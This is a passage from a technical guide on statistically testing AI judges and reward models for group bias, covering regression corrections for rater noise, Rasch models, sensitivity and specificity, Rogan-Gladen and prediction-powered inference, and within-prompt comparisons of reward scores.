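Rater noise also distorts comparisons between groups. Suppose answers in group A deserve 3.5 on average and answers in group B deserve 2.5, with a reliability of 0.8 in each group. Among answers with reference score R, the average deserved score is 0.2 times the group's mean plus 0.8R. At R = 3, that is 3.1 in group A and 2.9 in group B. An unbiased judge therefore appears to score group B 0.2 points lower than group A for answers with the same reference score, a gap as large as the acceptance limit in the earlier examples.

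The unconditional mean difference doesn't have this problem. The raters' random errors average out within each group, so the mean of J − R is zero in both groups and the differential bias is also zero.

Researchers use both conditional and unconditional comparisons. The standardized mean difference, the usual subgroup check in essay scoring, is unconditional. *Unveiling the Tapestry of Automated Essay Scoring* (2024) reports an unconditional measure and a "Conditional Score Difference", which compares demographic groups after adjusting for the human score. Rater noise distorts the conditional measure whenever the groups differ in average quality.

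*Play Favorites* (2025), which measures whether judges favor their own answers, also adjusts for human scores. If a judge's own answers are better than average, noise in those scores alone could make the judge appear to favor itself. But the estimates stayed similar when other AI judges' scores replaced the human ones, so noise is less likely to explain them all.

The unconditional difference also has a weakness. A judge that follows the same line for two groups can still have a different bias in each if the groups differ in quality, as the earlier example of a judge that avoids extreme scores showed. A tester therefore needs a way to compare answers of similar quality without creating a false gap.

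Sunkavalli solved this by sorting answers according to one rater's scores and comparing the judge's scores with a second rater's. If the first rater overrated an essay by chance, the second probably did not, so a perfect judge shows no average difference from the second rater at any level. The method also works for comparing groups. Among answers that the first rater scored 3, those from group B deserve lower scores on average, but the second rater also scores them lower, so a perfect judge still shows no average difference.

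Sunkavalli applied this check to four sets of English essays, each marked by two trained raters. In two sets, all 11 judges were harsher on strong essays than on weak ones. The third set didn't show this pattern, and the fourth, which contained long narratives, showed the reverse. A tester therefore can't assume that a judge that compresses the scale on one task will do so on another.

The same idea gives an estimate of the slope that rater noise does not shrink:

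β = covariance of J and R₁ / covariance of R₂ and R₁

Here R₁ and R₂ are the two raters' scores. The method needs raters whose errors are independent of each other and of the judge's. With three raters, the tester can use each in turn for sorting and average the results.

### Which score belongs on the horizontal axis

In addition to the standard Bland-Altman plot, FDA recommends a "modified" version that puts the reference value on the horizontal axis instead of the mean of the two scores. Statisticians disagree about this version. Bland and Altman (1995) warned in *Comparing methods of measurement* that it will always appear to show a relation between the difference between the two scores and the size of the measurement, even when there is none. Taffé and colleagues recommend it over the standard plot when the reference is almost free of error.

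Both are right about different references. The table gives the slope that each plot would show when the deserved scores have a variance of 1.0:

| True β | Judge's error variance | Reference's error variance | True slope of the error | Slope against the mean | Slope against the reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | −0.20 |
| 1.00 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | +0.12 | 0 |
| 1.00 | 0 | 0.25 | 0 | −0.12 | −0.20 |
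| 0.75 | 0.44 | 0 | −0.25 | 0 | −0.25 |

The modified plot is correct only when the reference has no error. The standard plot shows a slope whenever the two sets of scores have different variances, so *The correlation between baseline score and post-intervention score* advises checking the variances first. However, equal variances do not guarantee a correct plot. In the last row, the judge compresses the scale, which reduces the variance of its scores, but its random errors increase the variance by the same amount. The standard plot is therefore flat and does not show the proportional error.

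Taffé and colleagues simulated almost exactly this case, with a true β of 0.75 where the standard plot suggested 0.99. They found a similar contrast in real data from a phone app that estimates the calories in a photographed meal. When they compared the app with a dietitian's weighed measurements, the standard plot made the app look nearly unbiased, but the modified plot showed that it overestimated small meals and underestimated large ones.

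The blood analyzer used to test an oximeter is accurate enough for the modified plot and for FDA's rule, which sorts readings by their blood values and limits differential bias separately at low and high saturations. A tester of AI judges who sorted answers into ranges of the human reference score in the same way would bring back the false gap between groups. The tester should instead use one rater's scores to define the ranges and the other raters' scores as the reference.

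### Deming regression and its relatives

If the tester knows the reliability, the simplest correction is to divide the ordinary slope by it. Each group needs its own reliability. With a rater error variance of 0.25, the reliability is 0.80 in a group whose deserved scores have a variance of 1.0, but 0.67 in a group where the variance is 0.5. If both groups were corrected with the same reliability, a perfect judge would appear to treat their strong answers differently.

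Simulation-extrapolation is another correction. The analyst adds extra noise to the data, records how much the slope shrinks, and extrapolates back to zero noise. *What Makes a Good Response?* (2026) used it in a study of interviews where AI judges supplied some of the explanatory variables. Some effects lost statistical significance, but the most important one remained.

**Deming regression** allows for error in both scores. It needs the ratio λ, which is the judge's error variance divided by the reference's error variance. Write S(J) and S(R) for the variances of the two sets of scores and C for their covariance. Then:

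β = [S(J) − λS(R) + √((S(J) − λS(R))² + 4λC²)] / 2C

α = mean of J − β × mean of R

Suppose a judge has a true slope of 0.75, the deserved scores have a variance of 1.0, and the error variance is 0.25 in both J and R, so that λ = 1. Then S(J) is 0.8125, S(R) is 1.25 and C is 0.75. Ordinary regression estimates the slope as 0.75 / 1.25 = 0.60, and Deming regression gives the correct 0.75.

λ is hard to estimate. Disagreements between raters on the same answer give the reference's error variance, but running the judge twice measures only its repeatability, not its full error variance. Laboratories have a similar problem. In *Precision Profile Weighted Deming Regression for Methods Comparison*, Hawkins and Kraker (2025) compared two vitamin D tests using error variances from earlier studies, and the scatter around the line was 2.5 times what those variances implied.

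That mattered little for vitamin D because the two tests correlated at 0.95. At that correlation, if both sets of scores have the same variance, changing λ from 0.25 to 4 only moves the slope from 1.03 to 0.97. At a correlation of 0.5, the same change moves it from 1.65 to 0.61. The judges' correlations with human scores on Sunkavalli's Brazilian essays were between 0.47 and 0.56, so the conclusion could have depended heavily on the guess for λ. The estimate from two raters' covariances is safer because it doesn't need λ.

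**Passing-Bablok regression** draws a line through each pair of points and takes the median of the slopes, with a small adjustment for steep negative slopes. It assumes no particular error distribution and resists outliers. When Hawkins and Kraker deliberately corrupted two of 100 readings, its slope stayed at 1.03, while the slope from their own weighted Deming method fell from 1.03 to 1.00. But they note that it works less well when the correlation is lower or one instrument is more precise than the other. Both conditions are likely with AI judges.

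**Precision-weighted Deming regression** handles errors whose size changes along the scale by giving less weight to readings where errors are larger. Hawkins and Kraker model the error variance as σ² + (κt)², which is nearly constant at low values of t and grows at high ones. Their method can estimate σ and κ from the data when there is no outside estimate, but it still needs the ratio between the two instruments' error variances. In simulations, it was usually almost as precise as a method given the true error variances. It did worst when one instrument was much more precise than the other.

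In *Multiple Instrument Methods Comparison by Precision-weighted Deming Regression*, Hawkins and Kraker (2026) extended the method to several instruments, fitting a line for each against the consensus of all the instruments. In one example, they compared eight combinations of preparation method, instrument and reagent lot on 83 samples. Changing the preparation method or the instrument lowered the slope by about 0.03. A tester could compare several judges this way, but should measure them against the human reference rather than their consensus, since judges can share an error.

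### Comparing the lines of two groups

After fitting a line for each group, the tester can calculate the differential bias at any quality t:

(α(B) − α(A)) + (β(B) − β(A)) × t

It is better to calculate the gap between the groups at a few scores that matter, such as the pass mark, than to compare intercepts alone. The intercept α is rarely useful by itself because it is the predicted judge score for an answer that deserves a 0, a score that doesn't exist on a scale of 1 to 5. If the judge has α = 0 and β = 1 in group A, and α = 0.75 and β = 0.75 in group B, the gap is +0.25 at a score of 2, zero at 3 and −0.25 at 4. Resampling whole prompts and refitting both lines each time gives a confidence interval for each gap, which can then be compared with the acceptance limit.

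These intervals are wider than the one for the overall gap. If each group has 400 items, the differences vary around each line with a standard deviation of 0.80, and the reference scores have a standard deviation of 1.0, the interval is about ±0.11 at the average reference score and ±0.16 one point away from it. Narrowing the second interval to ±0.11 would take twice as many items, and correcting for rater noise would take even more.

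All three methods work less well on a 5-point scale. The scale's floor and ceiling bend the line near the ends. Precision weighting of this form assumes that errors grow with the score, but on a short scale they shrink at both ends. If the judge and a single rater both give whole numbers, Passing-Bablok regression can choose from only 11 positive slopes, which don't include 0.8. A straight line also misses errors concentrated in the middle of the scale. *Quality-Conditioned Agreement in Automated Short Answer Scoring* found high agreement on fully correct and fully incorrect answers, and lower agreement on those in between.

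### Latent-quality and Rasch models

A latent-quality model places each answer on a continuous, unobserved scale and estimates the cutoffs at which people and the judge move from one score to the next, so it doesn't assume that the steps between scores are equal. In one such model, the regression of Maia Polo and colleagues, the judge's position for an answer is βZ + γX, where Z is the quality according to people and X the text properties. If X is 1 for group B and 0 for group A, γ is the judge's differential bias. To let the proportional error differ between the groups too, a tester would have to add an X × Z term.

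The model has no term for judge errors that X doesn't explain. Such errors would cause the same kind of distortion as rater noise, but in the opposite direction. Among answers with the same judge score, those from the weaker group would deserve lower scores on average, so an unbiased judge would appear to overrate them.

The many-facet Rasch model is an older alternative, which testing organizations use to adjust for strict and lenient human raters. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) describes it and notes that evaluation frameworks treat an automated scorer as one more rater. The model predicts the odds that a rater gives score k instead of k − 1:

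log(P(k) / P(k − 1)) = θ − δ − ρ − τ(k)

Here θ is the quality of the answer, δ the difficulty of the criterion, ρ the severity of the rater and τ(k) the threshold for score k. The tester can measure differential bias by subtracting a further term for each combination of judge and group. These terms are in log-odds, so the tester has to convert them into expected points before comparing them with an acceptance limit.

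Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, fitted this model to nine language models' ratings of how hateful social media comments were, using human ratings to fix the scale. Of 126 terms for combinations of a language model and a targeted group, 82 were statistically significant. All nine language models rated comments about Muslims as hateful more readily than expected, while most rated comments about gay people as hateful less readily than expected. Because the tests were for a difference of any size and used 5,990 comments, some of the significant differences may be too small to matter.

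Because the Rasch model fixes the slope at 1, its group terms behave much like the unconditional mean difference. Rater noise has little effect on them, but a judge that compresses the scale can appear biased when the groups differ in average quality.

The model also shows whether a rating scale works as intended. For the items on dehumanization, violence and genocide, Sachdeva and Boudol found thresholds out of order, so a higher rating did not always require a more hateful comment. The models' ratings for violence still agreed well, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.758. The usual remedy for disordered thresholds is to merge neighboring ratings.

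AI judges can fit a Rasch model well and still disagree with people. In *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment*, Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026) fitted separate Rasch models to scores from eight human raters and from 17 small open-weight judges on the same 1,600 summaries. Both models fitted acceptably, and the quality estimates from the judges were more reliable (0.95) than those from the human raters (0.86). Yet the two sets of estimates correlated at only 0.37. With just the expert raters and the seven largest judges, the rank correlation was 0.69.

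A Rasch model can also fit poorly without changing the main result. Sunkavalli's judges scored five aspects of each essay in one response, and those scores resembled one another more than the model predicts. The model still ranked the judges by severity in the same order as their average differences from the human scores. Every judge had scored every essay, so the averages were already comparable. A Rasch model is more useful when each human rater scores only some of the answers, because the answers scored by more than one rater make it possible to tell a strict rater from a weak batch of answers.

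## Judges that give pass or fail verdicts

Many judges pass or fail each answer. If a pass counts as 1 and a fail as 0, the judge's verdict minus the human verdict can only be −1, 0 or +1. A Bland-Altman plot of 800 such items has at most four visible points, so a table of four counts is clearer. Limits of agreement don't make sense for these verdicts either. If a judge wrongly passes 5% of answers and wrongly fails another 5%, the limits are ±0.62, a difference that no single item can have.

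The bias is still meaningful, because it equals the judge's pass rate minus the true pass rate. But wrong passes and wrong fails cancel out. If 60 of 100 answers are good, and the judge wrongly fails 12 of those and wrongly passes 12 of the other 40, the bias is zero even though 24 verdicts are wrong.

### Sensitivity and specificity in each group

Medical researchers keep the two kinds of error apart when they evaluate diagnostic tests. For a judge:

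- sensitivity (Se) is the share of truly good answers that the judge passes
- specificity (Sp) is the share of truly bad answers that the judge fails

"Truly good" means good according to the human reference. If θ is the share of a group's answers that are truly good, then:

judge's pass rate = Se × θ + (1 − Sp) × (1 − θ)

A judge with the same error rates in two groups can have a different bias in each if the groups differ in how many answers deserve to pass. With sensitivity and specificity both at 0.90, the judge passes 58% of answers in a group where 60% deserve to pass, a bias of −2 percentage points. In a group where 90% deserve to pass, it passes 82%, a bias of −8 points. A tester who looked only at this 6-point gap might wrongly conclude that the judge was stricter with the second group's good answers.

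Suppose people have labeled 200 answers in each of two groups, and 60% of the answers in both are good. The judge's results, with 95% intervals, are:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Good answers passed | 108 of 120 | 90 of 120 |
| Sensitivity | 0.90 (0.83 to 0.94) | 0.75 (0.67 to 0.82) |
| Bad answers failed | 72 of 80 | 76 of 80 |
| Specificity | 0.90 (0.81 to 0.95) | 0.95 (0.88 to 0.98) |

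These are Wilson intervals, which stay between 0 and 1 and work better than the usual formula when counts are small. The gap in sensitivity is 0.15, with an interval from 0.06 to 0.24, so the judge rejects more of group B's good answers. The gap in specificity is 0.05 in the other direction, with an interval from −0.03 to 0.13, so it is unclear whether the judge also catches more of group B's bad answers.

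The rarer kind of answer determines how many labels a test needs. If specificity is 0.90 in both groups, the test needs about 190 bad answers per group to have an 80% chance of showing that the groups differ by less than 0.10. If one answer in ten is bad, people have to label about 1,900 answers per group to find that many.

Pooled accuracy can hide large differences between prompts. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (Crayton, 2026) studied an automatic scorer that flagged answers making unsupported claims about invented films, cities and scientists. Over 288 answers, its F1 score, a common summary of accuracy, was a respectable 0.916. But it wrongly flagged 1 of 38 harmless answers under one prompt and 7 of 21 under another. With so few harmless answers per prompt, a test across all six prompts did not establish that the error rates differed (p = 0.11). Crayton estimates that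 detecting a 10-point difference would take about 292 harmless answers per prompt. The reference labels also came from another language model, not from people.

### Judges that pass almost everything

*Beyond Consensus* (Jain, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025), a study from the National University of Singapore, had 14 language models write feedback on 366 buggy Python programs by high-school students, then had all 14 check one another's feedback. Human experts labeled the feedback from six of the models. Most of the judges had very low specificity, failing less than 25% of the invalid feedback, though they passed more than 96% of the valid feedback.

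This didn't show in overall accuracy because only about 7.5% of the feedback was invalid. On such data, a judge with 96% sensitivity and 25% specificity is right about 91% of the time, but a judge that passed everything would be right 92.5% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest specificity, 53.5%, and the lowest sensitivity, 83.8%. It caught more than twice as much invalid feedback as most of the other judges, but its accuracy would be only about 82%.

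Low specificity also makes systems look more alike than they are. The experts judged 86.5% of GPT-4's feedback and 95.4% of Claude Opus 3's to be valid. A judge with the error rates above would mark about 93% and 95% as valid, shrinking the gap from 9 points to 2.

Voting helped only a little. A majority vote of the 14 judges had a specificity of 19.2%. Rejecting feedback whenever at least four judges rejected it raised specificity to 30.9%, with a sensitivity of 95.5%. The models all date from 2025 or earlier, so newer judges may do better, and the study covers only one task.

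Seeing the output under review may be part of the problem. In *Reliability of LLM Judges for Evaluating Entity Alignment*, three models rated a system's decisions on whether two database records matched. The chance that they scored a correct decision above an incorrect one ranged from 0.12 to 0.87, where 0.5 is guessing. When the same models judged the records without seeing the system's decision, they told matches from non-matches better, with values of 0.93 to 0.95 on medical records. A tester can use this approach when a task has one right answer, but feedback on a program can be valid in many ways.

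### Kappa and exam statistics

Kappa is hard to compare between groups because it depends on the pass rate as well as on the judge. In the example, kappa is 0.79 in group A and 0.66 in group B, but if 90% of group A's answers were good instead of 60%, its kappa would fall below group B's.

In an extreme case from *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology*, two examiners agreed on 53 of 60 eyes, but kappa was only 0.18 because 52 of the agreements were on "yes". *High Agreement and High Prevalence* found that the effect becomes noticeable once more than 60% of cases fall in one category, and pass rates are often above that level.

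Statistics from classical test theory, which exam designers use to measure reliability, have a similar weakness. Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, had Claude Haiku 4.5 check answers to science questions against ten yes-or-no criteria. Because Zhu had constructed the answers, the correct verdicts were known. On the 180 answers for which the judge's output was readable, it got 4.72% of the verdicts wrong.

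One of the statistics, KR-20, measures how consistently a set of yes-or-no items ranks the people who take an exam:

KR-20 = K / (K − 1) × (1 − Σp(1 − p) / σ²)

Here K is the number of criteria, p is the share of answers that meet each one, and σ² is the variance of the total scores. KR-20 was 0.522 for the judge's verdicts and 0.523 for the correct verdicts. A perfect judge would therefore have had almost the same KR-20, so the low value is not evidence that the judge was unreliable. In simulations with the judge's error rate held fixed, Zhu moved KR-20 from 0.01 to 0.68 by changing how widely the answers varied in quality. A group of answers of similar quality will have a low KR-20 however well the judge scores them.

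Two other exam statistics, the dependability index and Livingston-Lewis accuracy, also understated the judge's accuracy. Its pass or fail decisions were right 90% to 96% of the time, depending on whether an answer had to meet four, five, six or seven criteria. The dependability index was only 0.54 to 0.68 even for verdicts with no errors, because it measures how far scores lie from the pass mark. Livingston-Lewis accuracy was 0.75 to 0.85, because it estimates whether a decision would stay the same with a different choice of criteria.

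Zhu recommends calculating any such statistic on the correct verdicts too, and always reporting the judge's two error rates. This judge was lenient. It accepted 10.4% of the criteria that answers did not meet and rejected only 0.1% of those they met. Five of the 130 criteria accounted for 25 of its 85 errors, so a tester would know which ones to rewrite.

### Correcting a group's pass rate

If the tester knows a judge's error rates, they can work back from its pass rate, p, to the true one. Solving the earlier equation for θ gives the Rogan-Gladen formula, which epidemiologists have used since 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test:

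θ = (p + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1)

The formula estimates the pass rate of a whole group and changes no single verdict, so whether to adjust scores by group is a separate decision. In the example, the judge passes 58% of group A and 47% of group B:

| | Group A | Group B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| True pass rate | 60% | 60% | 0 points |
| Judge's pass rate | 58% | 47% | 11 points |
| Corrected with each group's own rates | (0.58 − 0.10) / 0.80 = 60% | (0.47 − 0.05) / 0.70 = 60% | 0 points |
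| Corrected with average rates (0.825 and 0.925) | (0.58 − 0.075) / 0.75 = 67% | (0.47 − 0.075) / 0.75 = 53% | 15 points |

Correcting both groups with the average rates widens the false gap. The correction subtracts the same amount from both pass rates, which leaves the gap unchanged, and then divides by 0.75, which enlarges it. This divisor, Se + Sp − 1, is Youden's J. It equals 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to quality. For any judge in between, a shared correction enlarges the gap, so it cannot remove one that the judge created. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends the Rogan-Gladen formula for AI judges and suggests estimating separate error rates where a judge's errors depend on something like answer length.

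The correction can be large when an outcome is rare. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), a GPT-5.4 judge decided whether two reviewers of a scientific paper had made the same criticism, with a sensitivity of 87.1% and a specificity of 96.8%. With those rates, the formula corrects a reported 5% to about 2% but leaves a reported 20% almost unchanged. The formula is useless if a judge finds nothing. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a batch of conversations with AI agents in which the judge flagged no defects, so the corrected rate was zero or negative, even though human reviewers confirmed 23 defects.

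The corrected rate is also less certain than it looks, because sensitivity and specificity are themselves estimates. When the judge has scored a very large number of answers, the formula of Lee and colleagues for the variance of the corrected rate becomes:

variance = [(1 − θ)² × Sp(1 − Sp) / m₀ + θ² × Se(1 − Se) / m₁] / J²

Here m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of bad and good answers that people labeled. With the 200 labels per group in the example, the corrected rate is uncertain by ±5.2 points in group A and ±7.2 in group B. The human labels alone would give ±6.8, so in group B the tester would get a more precise estimate by ignoring the judge.

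By the same analysis, a judge with equal sensitivity and specificity needs about 0.85 on both to improve on the human labels when half the answers are good, and about 0.93 when 90% are good. Lee and colleagues tested seven judges on human votes from Chatbot Arena and none was accurate enough, though GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on an easier benchmark.

### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference gets more out of the same labels. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, developed it for scientists who have many machine predictions and few real measurements. For a judge, the calculation is:

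estimated pass rate = judge's pass rate on many answers − judge's bias on the labeled answers

In group B, that is 47% − (−13%) = 60%. The method needs no sensitivity or specificity, and it works for graded scores as well. Its 95% interval is:

±1.96 × √(s² / m + v / n)

Here s is the standard deviation of the differences on the m labeled answers, and v is the variance of the judge's scores on the n others. Since n can be very large, nearly all the uncertainty comes from s.

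If the judge is poor, s can be larger than the spread of the human verdicts themselves. A judge with error rates like those in the NUS study would give an interval of ±4.2 points with 200 labels, when the labels alone would give ±3.7. *PPI++* (2023) solves this by giving the judge a weight, λ:

estimated pass rate = human pass rate on the labeled answers + λ × (judge's pass rate on many answers − judge's pass rate on the labeled answers)

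With λ = 1, this is the original method, and with λ = 0 it ignores the judge. The method picks the value that makes the interval shortest. In the example, with 200 labels per group and a very large number of judge verdicts, the uncertainties in points are:

| Method | Group A | Group B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | ±6.8 | ±6.8 | ±9.6 |
| Rogan-Gladen, each group's own rates | ±5.2 | ±7.2 | ±8.9 |
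| Prediction-powered inference | ±4.4 | ±5.4 | ±7.0 |
| PPI++ | ±4.1 | ±4.9 | ±6.4 |

This order also holds beyond the example. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that prediction-powered inference has smaller variance than the Rogan-Gladen formula in large samples. They also prove that PPI++ with the best λ is as precise as possible for pass or fail verdicts.

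Lee and colleagues show that the Rogan-Gladen formula still works when the labeled answers are better or worse on average than the rest, as long as the judge's sensitivity and specificity are the same in both sets. This is an advantage over prediction-powered inference, which needs either a random sample of the group's answers or weights that restore the natural mix. Suppose the tester deliberately collects extra bad answers in group B, so that only 40% of the labeled ones are good. The judge's bias on them is −7 points instead of −13, and without those weights, prediction-powered inference estimates a pass rate of 54% instead of 60%.

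### A comparison on real data

In May 2026, Fiedler compared these methods in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*. The two groups were answers by Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B to multiple-choice questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark. The judges, Mistral Large and Gemma 4 31B, saw each model's reasoning without its final choice and decided whether it led to the correct answer. The answer key supplied the true verdicts. Fiedler used a third of the questions to estimate the judges' errors and the rest to test the corrections.

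The shared correction applied the judge's error rates on Qwen's answers to both models. A tester with labels for an old model and none for its new rival might do the same. With Mistral Large as the judge, the estimates of Gemma 3's lead over Qwen, in percentage points, were:

| | Mathematics | Biology |
|---|---|---|
| True lead | +0.3 | +4.8 |
| Raw verdicts | −4.6 (−7.8 to −1.6) | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) |
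| Rogan-Gladen, shared rates | −8.9 (−15.6 to −3.0) | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) |
| Rogan-Gladen, each model's own rates | −3.7 (−17.6 to +8.1) | −0.2 (−63.5 to +52.8) |
| PPI++, each model's own labels | −0.7 (−5.0 to +3.4) | +14.2 (+9.0 to +19.5) |

In biology, Mistral Large passed 98.8% of Qwen's correct answers but only 74.6% of Gemma 3's. Its J was 0.38 for Qwen and 0.09 for Gemma 3, which is barely better than guessing. The raw verdicts ranked the models in the wrong order, and the shared correction divided that error by 0.38, nearly tripling it. Using each model's own rates removed the false confidence but left an interval too wide to be useful. Only PPI++ ranked the models correctly, but it greatly overstated the lead. The other judge gave similar results. Fiedler concludes that when J is this low, the tester should weaken the claim instead of looking for a better formula.

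The mathematics result is a warning about how to check whether a shared correction is safe. The judge's J was 0.12 lower for Gemma 3 than for Qwen, with an interval from −0.25 to +0.02. An ordinary significance test would find no difference, yet the shared correction still reported a false deficit of 9 points. Fiedler derives the error that comes from correcting one group with another group's rates:

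error = [θ × (difference in Se) − (1 − θ) × (difference in Sp)] / J

Here θ is the true pass rate of the group whose rate is being corrected, and J is calculated from the group that supplied the error rates. If 60% of answers deserve to pass, an error of 0.05 in the sensitivity shifts the corrected rate by almost 4 percentage points when J is 0.8 and by 10 points when J is 0.3. The tester should therefore show that the two groups' error rates differ by less than a set limit, as in an equivalence test.

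Estimates that assume shared error rates can still be accurate. Jain and colleagues assumed that each judge's error rates were the same for every model whose feedback it checked, and fitted the rates to all 14 judges' verdicts together. With human labels for five models, their largest error in estimating the sixth model's share of valid feedback averaged 1.2 percentage points, compared with 15.8 without labels. But a tester can confirm that the rates are the same across groups only by labeling some answers from every group, and PPI++ can use those labels to estimate each group separately.

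## Reward models, whose scores have no unit

An AI judge that scores answers from 1 to 5, or as pass or fail, uses the same scale as its human raters, so a tester can subtract the human score from the judge's. Most reward models don't share a scale with human raters or with each other. One may score a good answer 3.2 and another may score the same answer −11, and subtracting a human rating of 4 from either score gives a meaningless number. However, the difference between one reward model's scores for two answers to the same prompt is meaningful, and a tester can base the whole test on such differences.

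### How comparisons become scores

The human preferences used to train a reward model usually compare two answers to the same prompt. The Bradley-Terry model, a 1952 model of paired comparisons, connects those preferences to scores. If r(x, y) is the score of answer y to prompt x, then:

P(answer 1 preferred) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The logistic function σ turns any number into a probability. A lead of 0 gives 50%, a lead of 0.41 gives 60% and a lead of 2 gives 88%. Training adjusts the scores to minimize the loss −log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)), where y⁺ is the preferred answer and y⁻ is the other one. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes this as logistic regression on score differences.

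Now add a constant c(x) to every score for one prompt:

(r(x, y₁) + c(x)) − (r(x, y₂) + c(x)) = r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)

*Poolwise* (2026) proves that adding a constant to all of a prompt's scores doesn't change the loss, the accuracy on pairs or the ranking of answers within that prompt, even if the constant is different for every prompt. Suppose a reward model scores two answers to a tax question 3 and 1, and two poems written for another prompt −5 and −7. The scores differ by 2 in both cases, so the model predicts an 88% preference for the higher-scoring answer each time. Adding 8 to both poems' scores would fit the training data equally well, so we can't tell from the data whether the poems are worse than the tax answers. Training still produces some constant for each prompt, but the human labels don't determine it.

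So a tester cannot calculate J − R for such a model, and a lower average score on one group of prompts is not evidence of bias in the sense used so far. A single score is also not the probability that an answer is correct. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) says that uses that need a probability, such as safety filters, require a further step to convert the scores into probabilities.

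Reward models trained by regression to predict ratings are an exception. *Poolwise* shows that their loss penalizes a shift away from the average rating for each prompt. The tester should therefore find out which loss the developer used. If the model was trained by regression on a 1-to-5 rating, the methods for graded judges still apply.

### When the group is a property of the answer

Dialect, length and format can all vary between two answers to one prompt. The tester can then use matched pairs, with both versions scored under the same prompt:

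1. For each prompt, prepare a version of the answer with the attribute and a version without it.
2. Subtract the score of the version without the attribute from the score of the version with it. Call the result D.
3. Ask several raters to choose between the versions, and record the share h who choose the one with the attribute. A tie counts as half.
4. Convert D into the share the reward model predicts, p = σ(D).
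5. Average p − h over all prompts, and compare the confidence interval with a limit set in advance.

If raters split evenly between the standard English and dialect versions of an answer, the correct prediction is that 50% prefer each. A reward model that scores the standard English version 0.41 higher predicts that 60% will prefer it, an error of 10 percentage points. The same 0.41 changes the prediction less when one answer is clearly better. If 80% of raters prefer the dialect answer, the model would predict 73%, and if 90% prefer it, the model would predict 86%.

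Each prompt's D has to be converted to a predicted share before averaging. If D is 4 for one prompt and −1 for another, the predicted shares are 98% and 27%, which average 63%. Averaging D first gives 1.5, which converts to 82%.

The conversion also assumes that the reward model is neither overconfident nor underconfident in general. The tester can check this by fitting a logistic regression of human choices on score differences, using ordinary pairs in which neither answer has the attribute. If the slope is 1, the tester can use the differences as they are. If it is 0.5, the tester should halve every D, and a gap of 0.41 then means a 55% preference instead of 60%.

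Some users only take the highest-scoring answer, so they care about a gap only when it changes which answer wins. *DynaCF* (2026) measures this by rewriting the better answer of a pair to neutralize its formatting, wordiness or tone, leaving the worse answer alone, and checking whether the worse answer now scores higher. Its measure of the size of the change is less useful for finding bias because it takes the absolute value, which loses the direction. It also gives a pair with no valid rewrite the same score as a perfectly stable one, which could make a reward model look more robust than it is.

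### When the group is a property of the prompt

If the groups are prompts in two languages or on two topics, no answer to a prompt in one group shares a prompt with an answer in the other. The tester can still check whether the reward model predicts people's choices equally well in both:

1. Collect two answers to each prompt, from the same systems in both groups.
2. Ask raters to choose between them.
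3. For each pair, calculate the predicted share for the answer with the higher reward score.
4. In each group, subtract the share of raters who chose that answer from the predicted share, and average the results.
5. Subtract one group's average from the other's.

The third step uses the higher-scoring answer because an arbitrary order would put both averages near 50% in any group. Suppose the reward model predicts an average of 75% in both groups, and raters choose the higher-scoring answer 73% of the time in group A and 62% in group B. The model is overconfident by 2 points in group A and by 13 in group B, a gap of 11 points. With one vote on each of 400 pairs per group, the 95% interval for the gap runs from about 5 to 17 points. Overconfidence on some pairs can offset underconfidence on others, so the tester should also plot the human shares against the predicted ones for each group.

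To test whether a reward model ranks two systems correctly, a tester can instead always put the same system's answer first. The averages are then that system's predicted and actual win rates for each group of prompts.

Accuracy alone is a poor substitute for this comparison, since it can be lower in one group just because the answers there are closer in quality and people disagree about them more.

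When each prompt exists in two versions, A and B, there is another option. The tester scores the same two answers under both versions and sees whether the lead changes:

(r(B, y₁) − r(B, y₂)) − (r(A, y₁) − r(A, y₂))

Each prompt's constant cancels within its own bracket. This separates errors that could change which answer wins from gaps that training on comparisons never determined.

*Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) found two kinds of scoring error in one reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B. The study sampled 16 answers per prompt, changed only the race or sex mentioned in the prompt, and scored the same answers under both versions. Scores averaged about 0.24 higher under prompts that mentioned a white or a male person. That constant gap does not affect GRPO, a training method that compares only answers to the same prompt. The reward model also gave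 answers a bonus under the version of the prompt they were written for, which affects training because it rewards a language model for tailoring its answers to race or sex.

A made-up example shows how to separate the two. Suppose answers written for men score 0.34 higher under the male prompt than under the female one, and answers written for women score 0.14 higher under the male prompt. The constant gap is the average of these two numbers, 0.24, and the bonus is half the difference between them, 0.10.

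The constant would still matter to someone who discards every answer below a fixed reward score, whatever the prompt. But converting the constant with σ into a "56% preference" would be a mistake, because no rater chose between the two prompts.

### Comparing reward models with different scales

Raw gaps are hard to compare between reward models. In one of Yang's tests, the standard deviation of the scores ranged from 0.06 in one model to 3.97 in another, so a gap of 0.1 would be very large in the first and trivial in the second. The usual remedy is to divide by the spread of scores within a prompt:

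- within-prompt spread: s = √(average over prompts of the variance of the scores for that prompt)
- standardized gap: average D / s

Every reward model should score the same set of ordinary answers, perhaps 20 per prompt. The divisor for a score gap should be the standard deviation within prompts, because the standard deviation of all scores together includes the arbitrary constants that differ between prompts. If scores have a standard deviation of 2 within prompts and 6 between them, the total is √(4 + 36), or 6.3. Dividing by the total would shrink a gap of 0.41 from 0.2 standard deviations to 0.06.

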